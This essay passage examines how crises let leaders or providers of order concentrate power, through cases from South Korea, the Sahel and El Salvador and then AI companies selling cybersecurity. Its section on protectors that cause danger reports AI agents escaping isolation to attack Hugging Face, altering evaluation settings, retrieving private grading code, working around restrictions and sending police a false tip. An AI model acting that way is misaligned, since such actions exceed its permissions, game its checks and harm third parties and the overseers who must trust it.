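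Yoon appealed, and the case was still before the courts in early December 2026. In July the Supreme Court had upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December an appeals court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. On 3 December Lee, now president, had promised safeguards, including constitutional reform (Ji, 2026, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*).

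South Korea's institutions narrowly held. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. Chin and Wright find it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, a mistake a more careful president would avoid.

### Soldiers the government cannot do without

A leader who calls on soldiers may also lose power to them. *Contracting on Violence* (2013), a formal model of dictatorships by the political scientist Milan Svolik, treats this as a case of moral hazard, in which someone hired to do a job can use the position for their own ends. A government facing a violent threat has to give its army weapons, money and freedom to act, which the army can then use against the government.

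Suppose a small army leaves a 30 per cent chance that rebels will win and a 5 per cent chance of a coup. A large army reduces the first risk to 5 per cent but raises the second to 20 per cent. If we treat these as separate ways to lose power, the large army lowers the government's total risk from 35 to 25 per cent, so building it makes sense even though it quadruples the risk of a coup. If the rebels had only a 5 per cent chance to begin with, the government would do better to keep the army small.

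In Svolik's model, civilian governments also bargain with the army, and military intervention is most likely when the threat is moderate. The government then needs the army but tries to limit its resources and influence, and each side may misjudge how far it can push the other. If the threat is weak, the government can rely on the police and keep the army out of politics, while if it is overwhelming, the government gives the army almost everything it asks for, so officers have little reason to stage a coup. Svolik's data on dictatorships fitted this pattern, although he had to estimate the level of threat indirectly.

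Coups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, are a test of Svolik's model. Jihadist groups held or threatened much of the countryside in Mali and Burkina Faso but could not take the capitals, which puts the threat roughly in the model's middle range. Officers overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020, and Colonel Assimi Goïta removed the civilian leaders of the transition in May 2021. In Burkina Faso, jihadists killed about 50 gendarmes at Inata in November 2021, after the men had complained of running out of food. Soldiers took power in January 2022, promising to fight the war properly. In September 2022, after more defeats, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew the new ruler with the same promise.

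Events in both countries support the idea that a war gives soldiers a reason and the means to intervene. But Burkina Faso's soldiers complained that they had received too little support, so armies that governments neglect can be dangerous as well as those they strengthen. Traoré's coup also shows that replacing civilian leaders with an officer doesn't end the risk of a coup, since that officer depends on other officers.

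Niger fits this pattern less well. General Abdourahamane Tiani, who overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, commanded the presidential guard, not the troops fighting the jihadists. He justified the coup by citing worsening security, but violence had fallen in the first half of that year, according to the conflict monitor ACLED. Bazoum had reportedly been planning to dismiss him.

The juntas have not delivered the safety they promised. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, attributed more than 11,000 deaths in the Sahel in 2023 to violence involving Islamist militants, nearly three times as many as in 2020. The 2024 figure was about 10,000. Violence was already rising in Mali and Burkina Faso before the coups, so the juntas did not cause all of the increase, but their own forces added to it. Human Rights Watch found that Burkina Faso's army killed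 at least 223 villagers in one day in February 2024. In late 2025 jihadists blocked so much of the fuel going to Mali's capital, Bamako, that the government closed schools for two weeks.

The juntas have kept power despite failing to restore order. Bermeo calls a coup "promissory" when its leaders say they will soon restore democracy through elections, as the Sahel's rulers did. Burkina Faso's junta then extended its rule by five years in 2024. In 2025, Niger's junta gave Tiani a five-year term, and Mali's gave Goïta a five-year term that it could renew without an election. Claiming to provide order was enough for these juntas to take power, and they then treated the continuing disorder as a reason to stay.

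The same bargain could arise with a cyber command instead of an army, if a government came to depend on that command alone for protection from AI-assisted attacks. To seize the government, the command would still need armed support, unless it could get its way by threatening to stop protecting the people who control the armed forces.

### Telling a crisis from a pretext

A leader can use a real threat as a pretext. Peru had a dangerous insurgency, but the police could pursue Guzmán while Congress stayed open. How a leader uses his new powers is a better test of his motives than whether the threat is real. Yoon claimed to be fighting North Korea's supporters, but he sent special forces to the election commission. Marcos arrested senators and editors in Manila while claiming to fight rebels in the countryside.

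The timing of a crisis is another clue to whether it was staged, but a weak one on its own, because leaders often have political troubles when a genuine attack happens. Marcos was nearing the end of his time in office, and Hitler faced an election in six days.

Citizens can rarely apply either test on the first night. South Koreans could see that no invasion was under way, but after a cyberattack the government may know more than anyone else about what happened, and investigators can take weeks to identify the culprit. Germany's decree took less than a day. By the time outsiders could examine the evidence, a leader might already have arrested the people most likely to demand to see it. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, had less need to hide anything, because people living under gangs could see the threat for themselves.

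### Attempts that failed or never began

The high success rate of self-coups overstates the chance that a crisis will produce a dictator, because presidents who expect to fail usually don't try. GIGA reports that during President Park Geun-hye's impeachment, South Korean officers drew up a martial law plan for use against protesters if the court reinstated her. The court removed her and the officers never used the plan, so Chin and Wright's figures would not include it.

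The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers all types of coup, records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Coup-makers succeeded in 54 per cent of the cases in which they acted, but in only 41 per cent when known conspiracies are included. The data also omit the many other plots that must have left no trace.

Most governments that declare an emergency don't use it for a self-coup. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency in just three decades, whereas elected leaders have attempted only about a dozen self-coups with emergency declarations since 1945. This comparison leaves out slower erosion of democracy, so Lührmann and Rooney's estimate is also relevant to the fourth link of the argument, that institutions fail to limit whoever provides order.

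Institutions sometimes hold partly because the leader attacking them makes mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares five democracies that survived an incumbent's attempt to dismantle them with similar ones that did not. In the five that survived, the leaders lost their positions because of serious errors, including policy blunders and miscalculations. Yoon's record suggests that his incompetence also helped South Korea's democracy survive. A country that survives partly for this reason may be in more danger from a more competent president.

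A failed coup can help the ruler it was meant to remove. In research on dictatorships, Joan Timoneda argues that failed coups give rulers an opening to gather personal power that other crises, such as the start of a civil war, do not. Something similar happened in Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan already dominated an elected government. When part of the army tried to overthrow him in July 2016, many Turks went into the streets to defend that government. Erdoğan then governed under a state of emergency for two years, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that greatly expanded the presidency.

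## El Salvador: emergency rule with mass consent

President Nayib Bukele has removed almost every limit on his power, and large majorities of Salvadorans have approved of him throughout. Studies in richer countries suggest that fear shifts opinion only slightly, but Salvadorans had lived for decades under gangs that the state could not control. El Salvador is probably the best recent evidence for the argument that disorder opens the way to strongmen, although events did not happen in the order the argument predicts.

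### Life under the gangs

The two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, began in Los Angeles. In the 1990s the United States deported many of their members to El Salvador, which was just emerging from civil war, and by the 2010s the gangs had roughly 60,000 members. They extorted money from bus companies, market traders and small shops, and residents risked death if they crossed from one gang's territory into another's. In *El miedo ahora es otro* (2026), a BBC report in El Día, preschool teacher Adélia Rosales recalls walking to church with her children and learning of killings in their neighbourhood. She points out an alley where five bodies appeared.

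The gangs also kept people poor. The economists Nikita Melnikov, Carlos Schmidt-Padilla and María Micaela Sviatschi found that residents of gang territory had lower incomes and less education than people living only 50 metres outside it. One reason was that gangs restricted where residents could travel, and so where they could work.

Violence peaked in 2015, when El Salvador recorded 6,656 homicides, more than 100 per 100,000 people. No country outside a war zone had a higher rate.

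### Power first, emergency later

Bukele won the presidency in February 2019 with 53 per cent of the vote, defeating the two parties that had governed since the civil war. A year later he entered the Legislative Assembly with armed soldiers to press its members to approve a loan for security equipment, but they did not approve it that day.

Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won a two-thirds majority in the Legislative Assembly in 2021. On 1 May, at its first session, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, along with the attorney general, who had been investigating government officials. That September the replacement judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, although lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid this.

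El Salvador had 1,147 homicides in 2021, fewer than in any year since the civil war. Bukele took control of the courts that year, while the country was becoming safer. Years of violence and corruption had discredited his opponents, but the failure of institutions, the fourth link in the disorder argument, came before the emergency that supposedly made it necessary.

Between 25 and 27 March 2022, gangs killed 87 people. The Assembly declared a 30-day state of exception, which suspended several rights and extended the time police could hold people before bringing them to a judge from 72 hours to 15 days. It has kept renewing the measure ever since. By December 2026 the authorities had made more than 93,000 arrests, according to *Latest poll results in El Salvador* (Muth, 2026).

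Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. In July 2025 the Assembly changed the constitution to allow indefinite re-election, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting. La Nación's *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato tras una polémica reforma* (2026) reports that he is now seeking a third term. The election is set for 28 February 2027.

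### Secret deals and disputed numbers

Salvadoran governments had bargained with the gangs before. A truce in 2012 cut homicides by about 40 per cent in a year, but it broke down and killings rose to their 2015 peak. In 2020 the news site El Faro published prison records and intelligence reports indicating that Bukele's officials had also negotiated with MS-13, offering better prison conditions in return for fewer murders and electoral support. The US Treasury made similar accusations in December 2021, when it sanctioned the head of the prison system and another official. Bukele denies making any deal.

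El Faro later published recordings in which one of the sanctioned officials appears to tell a gang member that the killings of March 2022 followed the collapse of an agreement. If so, the government's bargaining helped cause the crisis it used to justify emergency rule. The government would then partly resemble Tilly's racketeer, who sells protection from a danger he creates, although Bukele did not create the gangs and later broke their control.

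How much the emergency reduced murder depends on the starting year. Homicides fell from 6,656 in 2015 to 114 in 2024, according to official figures. About half of that decline had happened by 2018, before Bukele took office, and 84 per cent by 2021. But homicides still fell by 90 per cent between 2021 and 2024, from 1,147 to 114.

The later figures leave out some violent deaths, including those of suspected gang members killed by police. Jeremy Giles estimated in *Foreign Policy* in 2024 that the government might be missing as many as 47 per cent of homicides. If that were true of the 2024 figure, the real number would be about 215, still less than a fifth of the 2021 total. Harlow (2026), in *Safety of Journalists Country Report*, notes that disappearances rose as homicides and extortion fell, so some killings may not be recorded at all. Even so, undercounting is unlikely to explain most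 of the decline.

Homicide figures also don't measure everything residents gained. When the gangs agreed not to fight one another in 2016, violence fell, but researchers who examined 50,000 extortion payments found that extortion rose by 15 to 20 per cent in areas where the gangs had previously competed. Fewer murders could therefore mean that the gangs were more secure. Unlike that agreement, the emergency also largely stopped the gangs from collecting money.

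### Are the polls believable?

Several pollsters have found similar levels of support. In the LPG Datos poll that Muth describes, 88.1 per cent of Salvadorans approved of Bukele's performance and 8.7 per cent disapproved. The 2026 poll by the Central American University (UCA), a Jesuit institution that has often criticised the government, found 87.8 per cent approval (Benavides, *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele*, 2026). CID Gallup found 94 per cent in October, in a survey of 600 people taken during a military operation to rescue four Salvadoran soldiers missing in Haiti (Diario El Mundo, *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*, 2026). Approval had been 92 per cent the month before, so the operation made little measurable difference.

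However, many people are afraid to criticise the government. In the UCA's 2024 survey, 85.3 per cent of respondents thought critics might suffer consequences, and 60 per cent said they had become more careful about sharing political opinions (El Salvador Now, *Fear is used by the government to keep people under control*, 2024). In an online poll of 1,000 adults in April 2025, Bukele's popularity was only 55 per cent (El Salvador Now, *Nayib Bukele’s Popularity Drops to 55%, Survey Says*, 2025). People may be franker online than with an interviewer, but online samples can leave out poorer and rural people.

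The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026) reports that 41.2 per cent of people in the November LPG Datos poll named no party when asked how they would vote. This may be another sign of caution, since some may have been hiding support for the opposition, but others may like Bukele and not care about his party.

If everyone who reported disapproval was sincere, about 43 per cent of those who reported approval would have to be lying out of fear for his true approval to be as low as 50 per cent. In Russia in 2015, the political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues used a method that let people reveal their opinion of Vladimir Putin without stating it directly. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, less than ten points below the figure from direct questions. The finding may not apply to El Salvador, but it shows that an authoritarian leader can be popular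 even where people have reason to be careful about what they say.

Bukele's ratings were also between 80 and 90 per cent before the emergency, when people had less reason to fear arrest. But many people already worried about speaking out. In El Salvador Now's *Latinobarometer* (2023), 61 per cent thought it could bring negative consequences, the same share as in 2020. Approval is probably somewhat lower than the polls indicate, but most Salvadorans very likely support him.

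### Comparing the risks

In 2015, the worst year of gang violence, about 1 in 960 of El Salvador's roughly 6.4 million people were murdered. Since the emergency began, the authorities have arrested an average of nearly 20,000 people a year, or about 1 in 300 of a population of about 6 million. The average Salvadoran has therefore been about three times as likely to be arrested in a year of emergency rule as to be murdered in 2015.

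That comparison makes the emergency look better in one way, because it uses the deadliest year. In 2021, the last full year before the emergency, the risk of murder was only about 1 in 5,000. But arrest is less serious than death, and many of those arrested did belong to gangs.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many innocent people were arrested. Bukele said in November 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. If a third of those arrested were innocent, wrongful arrests would have averaged about 6,600 a year, almost exactly the number of murders in 2015. A database covering the first months of the emergency, leaked to Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal, showed that police had accused more than 39,000 people of "unlawful association" and fewer than 150 of homicide.

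People can spend years in prison without a proper trial. Muth reports that a mass trial of 564 alleged Barrio 18 members began in early December 2026. The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario has counted at least 588 deaths in custody over 56 months and believes 94 per cent of the dead had no criminal profile (Diario Co Latino, *SJH denuncia 588 muertes en centros penales*, 2026). That total is about one death for every 160 arrests. Amnesty International and other groups put the minimum lower, at 470. In July 2026 Amnesty asked the state to investigate these deaths, along with allegations of torture and forced disappearance (Méndez, *Amnistía Internacional pide investigar torturas, desapariciones y muertes bajo custodia*, 2026).

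Adding the average of 126 prison deaths a year to the 114 official homicides of 2024 gives 240 deaths, far fewer than the 1,147 homicides of 2021. Emergency rule still looks beneficial if we count only deaths.

The harm also falls mostly on young men from poor neighbourhoods. If four-fifths of those arrested were men aged 18 to 40, about 1 in 13 of El Salvador's roughly one million men of that age would have been arrested since 2022, compared with about 1 in 270 of everyone else. A middle-aged shopkeeper could stop paying extortion while facing little risk of prison. Young men had also been the most likely to be murdered, so some of them gained a great deal too, but a mother whose son is in prison may feel she has exchanged one danger for another.

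This helps explain why only 3.1 per cent of respondents in the LPG Datos poll named arbitrary arrests or disrespect for human rights as Bukele's main failure. Muth writes that almost everyone knows of a wrongful arrest, but people also remember the extortion and the deadly boundaries between gangs. Many Salvadorans who accept the emergency have lived under both the gangs and the emergency, compared them, and prefer the emergency. Accepting it does not necessarily mean they are misinformed or hostile to liberty.

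### When voters trade liberty for security

In *Liberty, Security, and Accountability* (2022), the economists Gabriele Gratton and Barton Lee model a similar choice. Voters in their model regularly choose between a liberal government, which obeys the constitution, and an illiberal one, which does not. A liberal government gives them liberty worth L. But sometimes a danger arises that only an illiberal government can deal with, and voters lose S if the government is liberal. If they put the probability of that danger at μ, they expect to lose μS to it by choosing a liberal government.

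An illiberal government can also censor the news, which makes it harder for voters to tell when they no longer need it. Gratton and Lee call the resulting loss the accountability cost, A. Voters choose the illiberal government when

μS ≥ L + δA

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the future.

Suppose voters value liberty at 40 and the harm from the danger at 100, and the danger arises in 60 per cent of terms. Honest reporting is right nine times out of ten and indicates no danger in 42 per cent of terms. After such a report, the chance that the danger is present falls to 14 per cent. Voters then expect to lose 14 under a liberal government, which is less than the 40 they would lose by giving up liberty, so they choose liberty.

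But if an illiberal government suppresses all the evidence, voters know only that the danger arises in 60 per cent of terms, so they expect to lose 60 without the government's protection. That is more than the right-hand side of the formula, which is only about 56 even if they care a lot about the future (δ = 0.9), so they keep re-electing the government. With honest news, they would sometimes have returned to a liberal one. If the danger arose in only 30 per cent of terms, hiding everything would not work, because voters would expect to lose 30, which is less than the 40 that liberty is worth to them. The government would then have to let some good news through, and would eventually lose an election as a result.

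Gratton and Lee therefore predict that an illiberal government will outlast the danger that brought it to power, sometimes permanently. In an extension of their model, the government may also provoke new dangers or abolish elections when it gets the chance, so every period of illiberal rule carries some risk of permanent autocracy. Strong checks against a takeover lower that risk, but they can also make voters more willing to try an illiberal government, because voters expect to be able to remove it.

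El Salvador fits this model only partly, because Bukele advertises the safety of the streets instead of hiding it. But voters cannot observe whether the streets would stay safe if the emergency ended. If the imprisoned gang members would resume extortion once released, voters may have good reason to keep the emergency. If the gangs are finished, it does great harm for little benefit. The government decides whether to find out, and it gains from leaving the question open.

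Independent information is also becoming scarcer. The Salvadoran journalists' association recorded 311 attacks on journalists in 2023, including threats and harassment, according to CPJ's *A culture of silence threatens press freedom under El Salvador President Bukele* (2024). In a Cristosal survey of 128 civil society organisations, 85.9 per cent said they censored themselves (El Salvador Now, *Civil society organizations in El Salvador self-censor due to fear of reprisals*, 2024). Cristosal moved its staff abroad in July 2025, two months after police arrested its anti-corruption chief, Ruth López. In the LPG Datos poll, each opposition candidate was unknown to at least 60 per cent of respondents.

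In November 2026 Vice-President Félix Ulloa said that the emergency would end "when the people want". Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026) reports that he put public support for continuing it at 97 per cent, without giving details of the polls. He also said the emergency affected only gang members and had never restricted public freedoms. His condition suggests that the emergency depends on the public's continuing consent, but people who want to end it would have to campaign against it, and many are afraid to criticise the government at all.

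In October 2026, Latinobarómetro, a regional survey organisation, classified El Salvador as a dictatorship or autocracy but still found support for democracy among Salvadorans, according to Diario El Mundo's *Salvadoreños apoyan la democracia pero persiste indiferencia o preferencia por autoritarismo* (2026). Many voters may see Bukele's rule as democracy finally working for them. They would find out how much power they had given up only if they tried to remove him.

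### Imitators in Latin America

Ecuador's homicide rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 2019 to about 46 in 2023, as gangs fought over cocaine routes and prisons. In January 2024, after gunmen took over a television studio during a live broadcast, President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Voters approved most of his security proposals in a referendum that April and re-elected him a year later with about 56 per cent of the vote.

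Ecuador's homicide rate fell to about 39 per 100,000 people in 2024 but then reached a record of around 50 in 2025. Voters had supported harsh measures and Noboa, who promised more of them, but in another referendum in November 2025 they rejected all four of his proposals, including foreign military bases and an assembly to write a new constitution. The lack of results may have made them more willing to vote no, although they also had other complaints, including higher fuel prices.

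In Honduras, emergency rule did not make the government popular or keep it in power. The government declared a state of exception in December 2022 to fight extortion and renewed it repeatedly. Homicides fell from more than 35 per 100,000 people that year to about 26 in 2024, but the rate had already fallen by more than half between 2011 and 2022, and extortion continued. In the November 2025 election, the governing party's candidate came third with about 19 per cent of the vote. The winner, Nasry Asfura, took office in January 2026.

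Politicians can still win votes by promising to copy Bukele. In February 2026, Costa Ricans elected Laura Fernández, who had proposed states of exception in violent areas and supported a new prison modelled on El Salvador's. Costa Rica has far less violence than El Salvador once had, so such promises can appeal to voters who haven't lived through a state's collapse.

Bukele's policy is much harder to copy than his promises. His police arrested about 1.5 per cent of the population. The same share would be about 280,000 people in Ecuador, whose prisons hold little more than 30,000. Ecuador's gangs also earn money from international cocaine trafficking, which lets them buy better weapons and replace lost members. Salvadoran gangs were relatively poor and depended on local extortion. Bukele also controlled the courts and legislature before the mass arrests, whereas Ecuador's Constitutional Court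 has blocked some of Noboa's measures.

### Gangs and digital attackers

Salvadoran gang members were unusually easy to find. They had to live near the people they extorted, neighbours knew many of them by name, and older members often had gang tattoos. The police had also kept lists of suspects for years.

Even with these advantages, mass arrests catch many innocent people. Suppose there are 60,000 gang members among a million young men, and police correctly identify 90 per cent of the members but also suspect 3 per cent of the others. They will arrest 54,000 gang members and about 28,000 innocent men, so about a third of those arrested will be innocent.

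Suppose police could identify digital attackers equally well, and there were 100 of them among 100 million people with access to AI. Police would catch 90 attackers and arrest 3 million innocent people, or more than 33,000 for each attacker caught. They would probably do worse, because a digital attacker doesn't need a tattoo or territory and may live in another country. Soldiers on street corners, who can stop a man collecting extortion from shops, can't stop a program running on a rented server abroad.

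A government might instead try to control AI tools, for example by requiring users to prove their identity and monitoring what they do. Such measures would affect almost everyone, so more people would have a reason to object than in El Salvador, where the arrests fell mainly on a minority whom other voters could ignore. But monitoring harms each person much less than prison does, and people may hardly notice it.

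A leader could also arrest many people without stopping anonymous digital attacks. Salvadorans could judge the results by walking through a neighbourhood that had been closed to them or keeping money they used to hand over to gangs. People facing digital attacks would find it harder to tell whether reported incidents had fallen because of the arrests, better software or censorship. They would have less reason to trust a strongman than Salvadorans have to support Bukele, but they would also find it harder to prove that he had failed.

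## AI companies as providers of security

Soldiers can do little against digital attackers, but a better AI model might fix the weaknesses those attackers exploit. If digital attacks became a lasting danger, a company that owns such a model, or the government that decides who may use it, could therefore become the provider of order.

AI companies could gain power gradually by providing security, without anyone voting for a strongman. If attackers use models that anyone can get, and only stronger, restricted models can find and repair weaknesses quickly enough, hospitals, banks and ministries might connect their systems to the restricted models and let their own security staff go. The companies that own these models could then decide who gets protection and at what price. They would also learn a great deal about their customers' systems, and legislators who wanted to regulate them would have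 to consider what would happen if they withdrew their protection.

How much leverage the owners gain depends on the alternatives. Suppose a hospital would suffer ten successful break-ins a year without AI protection, one with the best model, and two with a rival company's model. Losing access to the best model would mean one more break-in a year if the hospital could switch to the rival, but nine more if there were no rival. The hospital's managers would accept many demands from the owners to avoid nine more break-ins a year.

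### What the companies offered by late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

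Anthropic wanted to give defenders time because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them. When it expanded the project, the company wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

Anthropic now offers two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Much of an approved bank's advantage over everyone else therefore comes from Anthropic's permission, which the company can grant or withdraw without building anything.

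Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. The middle level lets up to 75 people in an organisation attack systems they have authority to test. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows at most 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Most members must let Anthropic retain data about their use. The company may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

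OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is similar. Its Blue level is for individuals and organisations doing defensive work, and its Red level is for organisations doing more advanced testing. OpenAI's strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Paying does not guarantee access, and customers may not resell it. OpenAI may end a customer's access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services "or its business", according to the English terms on *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, its Lithuanian application page for organisations.

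Companies have good reasons to want this freedom. If criminals took over a bank's account, OpenAI would need to cut it off within minutes, before anyone could hold a hearing. But the same terms would also let a company cut off a critic as punishment.

Many hospitals will use these models without applying for them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes building Mythos into products that security teams at hospitals, utilities and financial firms already use. The products give these teams an alert or a suggested repair but don't let them instruct the model directly, which makes misuse harder. Governments are also encouraging such arrangements. DiMolfetta's *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (2026) describes a scheme that connects hospitals in South Carolina with free help from the security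 industry. A rural hospital that can't afford a security team gains a lot from this help, but it may also never hire a team of its own.

It is too early to say that institutions depend on the restricted models, because the programmes are only months old. The argument also requires that only the strongest models can keep attackers out, which so far isn't true. Britain's NCSC found that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn.

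### The US government's control over access

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could decide who used the best models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government only days before.

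On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

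Over 100 security specialists had asked the government in a letter to lift the restrictions on Anthropic (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They warned that taking away good defensive tools could help America's adversaries. They also said that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that many of them regularly used other models, and that Chinese models were only months behind. If so, the ban did limited harm, and Anthropic had less power over its customers than its own description of Mythos suggests.

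A president who can approve customers could protect friendly companies and leave an opposition newspaper exposed. There is no evidence that the administration chose customers for political reasons. The June restrictions did not last, and by November anyone could use Fable 5.2 and organisations could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2.

The government still has a role in the process. It helps review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, has a leading role in testing new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants access to models beyond those of the companies that have volunteered.

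### Protectors that cause danger

The companies that sell protection have also attacked other people's systems, apparently by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

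Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related incident on 19 July, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

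Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

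On the surface, AI companies fit Charles Tilly's description of a racketeer, who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, begins *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* with a comic version of this, from a television episode about a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt gives the US government a plan to pay off the national debt, knowing that officials will fail to follow it exactly. The economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks the yogurt best represents the people who will control AI, rather than AI itself.

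The yogurt planned the crisis, however, and nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to break into anything. They look more like a factory that accidentally pollutes a river and also sells water filters. The people downstream are harmed either way, but what would protect them depends on whether the harm is deliberate. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive enough that the factory's owners fix the leak, whereas a racketeer makes money from the danger and will keep it going unless somebody stops him by force.

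A company could drift from one position towards the other without anyone planning an attack. If protection became its main source of income, its managers would have less reason to want software that no longer needed protecting. Anthropic's recent conduct is evidence against such a drift. It has offered $35 million in credits to repair open-source software, which reduces the need for protection. It also charges $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) for Mythos 5.2, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. However, low prices are also a good way to attract customers who later find it hard to leave.

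Developers also create danger indirectly, because abilities that first appear in their models reach freely available models some months later. Each developer can argue that its competitors would have made the same advance anyway. This is a reasonable defence for one company but a weaker one for all of them together, especially if they can agree to slow down.

OpenAI has suggested that AI companies might provide security. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

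Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

A working agreement could slow the spread of dangerous abilities and stop any one company from getting far ahead of the rest. But if companies could game the measure, one might appear to respect the limit while keeping a much stronger model for itself. An agreement among the leading companies could also make it easier for them to act together against their customers.

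### From market power to political power

Carvalho describes how companies that sell a useful service could come to influence governments. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. In his scenario, governments desperate for economic growth and afraid of falling behind China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and guard their models against foreign spies. Eventually the companies merge with the military and the intelligence agencies into what he calls "the AI complex".

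Customers meanwhile find it harder to leave, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a bank replaces a security team that costs $8 million a year with an AI service that costs $3 million. Rebuilding the team later would cost $20 million on top of the $8 million a year. Over five years, that comes to $60 million, or $12 million a year. If no rival offers a similar service, the supplier can raise its price to just under $12 million a year, almost four times the original price.

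Carvalho expects this economic power to become political power in several ways. The companies could spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. If AI put many people out of work, governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed benefits. Companies that could make up the shortfall would gain a say in how governments spent the money. The companies could also coerce people and organisations they disliked by denying them the best models.

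The companies might not even have to refuse openly. Carvalho notes that customers could find it hard to prove that somebody had weakened their AI agents. This would be especially hard to prove with security. A newspaper whose protection had quietly become worse would notice more break-ins, but it could easily blame them on better attackers.

All of this could happen without disorder, but frequent attacks would speed it up. A bank losing customers' money every week has little time to compare suppliers or negotiate an exit clause.

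Carvalho also describes a more hopeful world in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. Small organisations and even individuals could have their own systems, and no company could threaten to cut off their access. He thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model that had apparently cost little to train. But he warns that a government might restrict AI to keep it from terrorists and hostile states, and so protect the leading companies from competition.

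That warning is probably the strongest link between disorder and concentrated power in this part of the argument. Wide access to AI weakens the companies' hold, as Naam and other supporters of openness hope. But if it also leads to attacks that frighten governments into banning open-weight models, the companies could gain a legal monopoly they would never have won in the market.

### Rulers who need fewer people

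Even dictators have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, as many did to varying degrees in South Korea in 2024, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need, even in established democracies.

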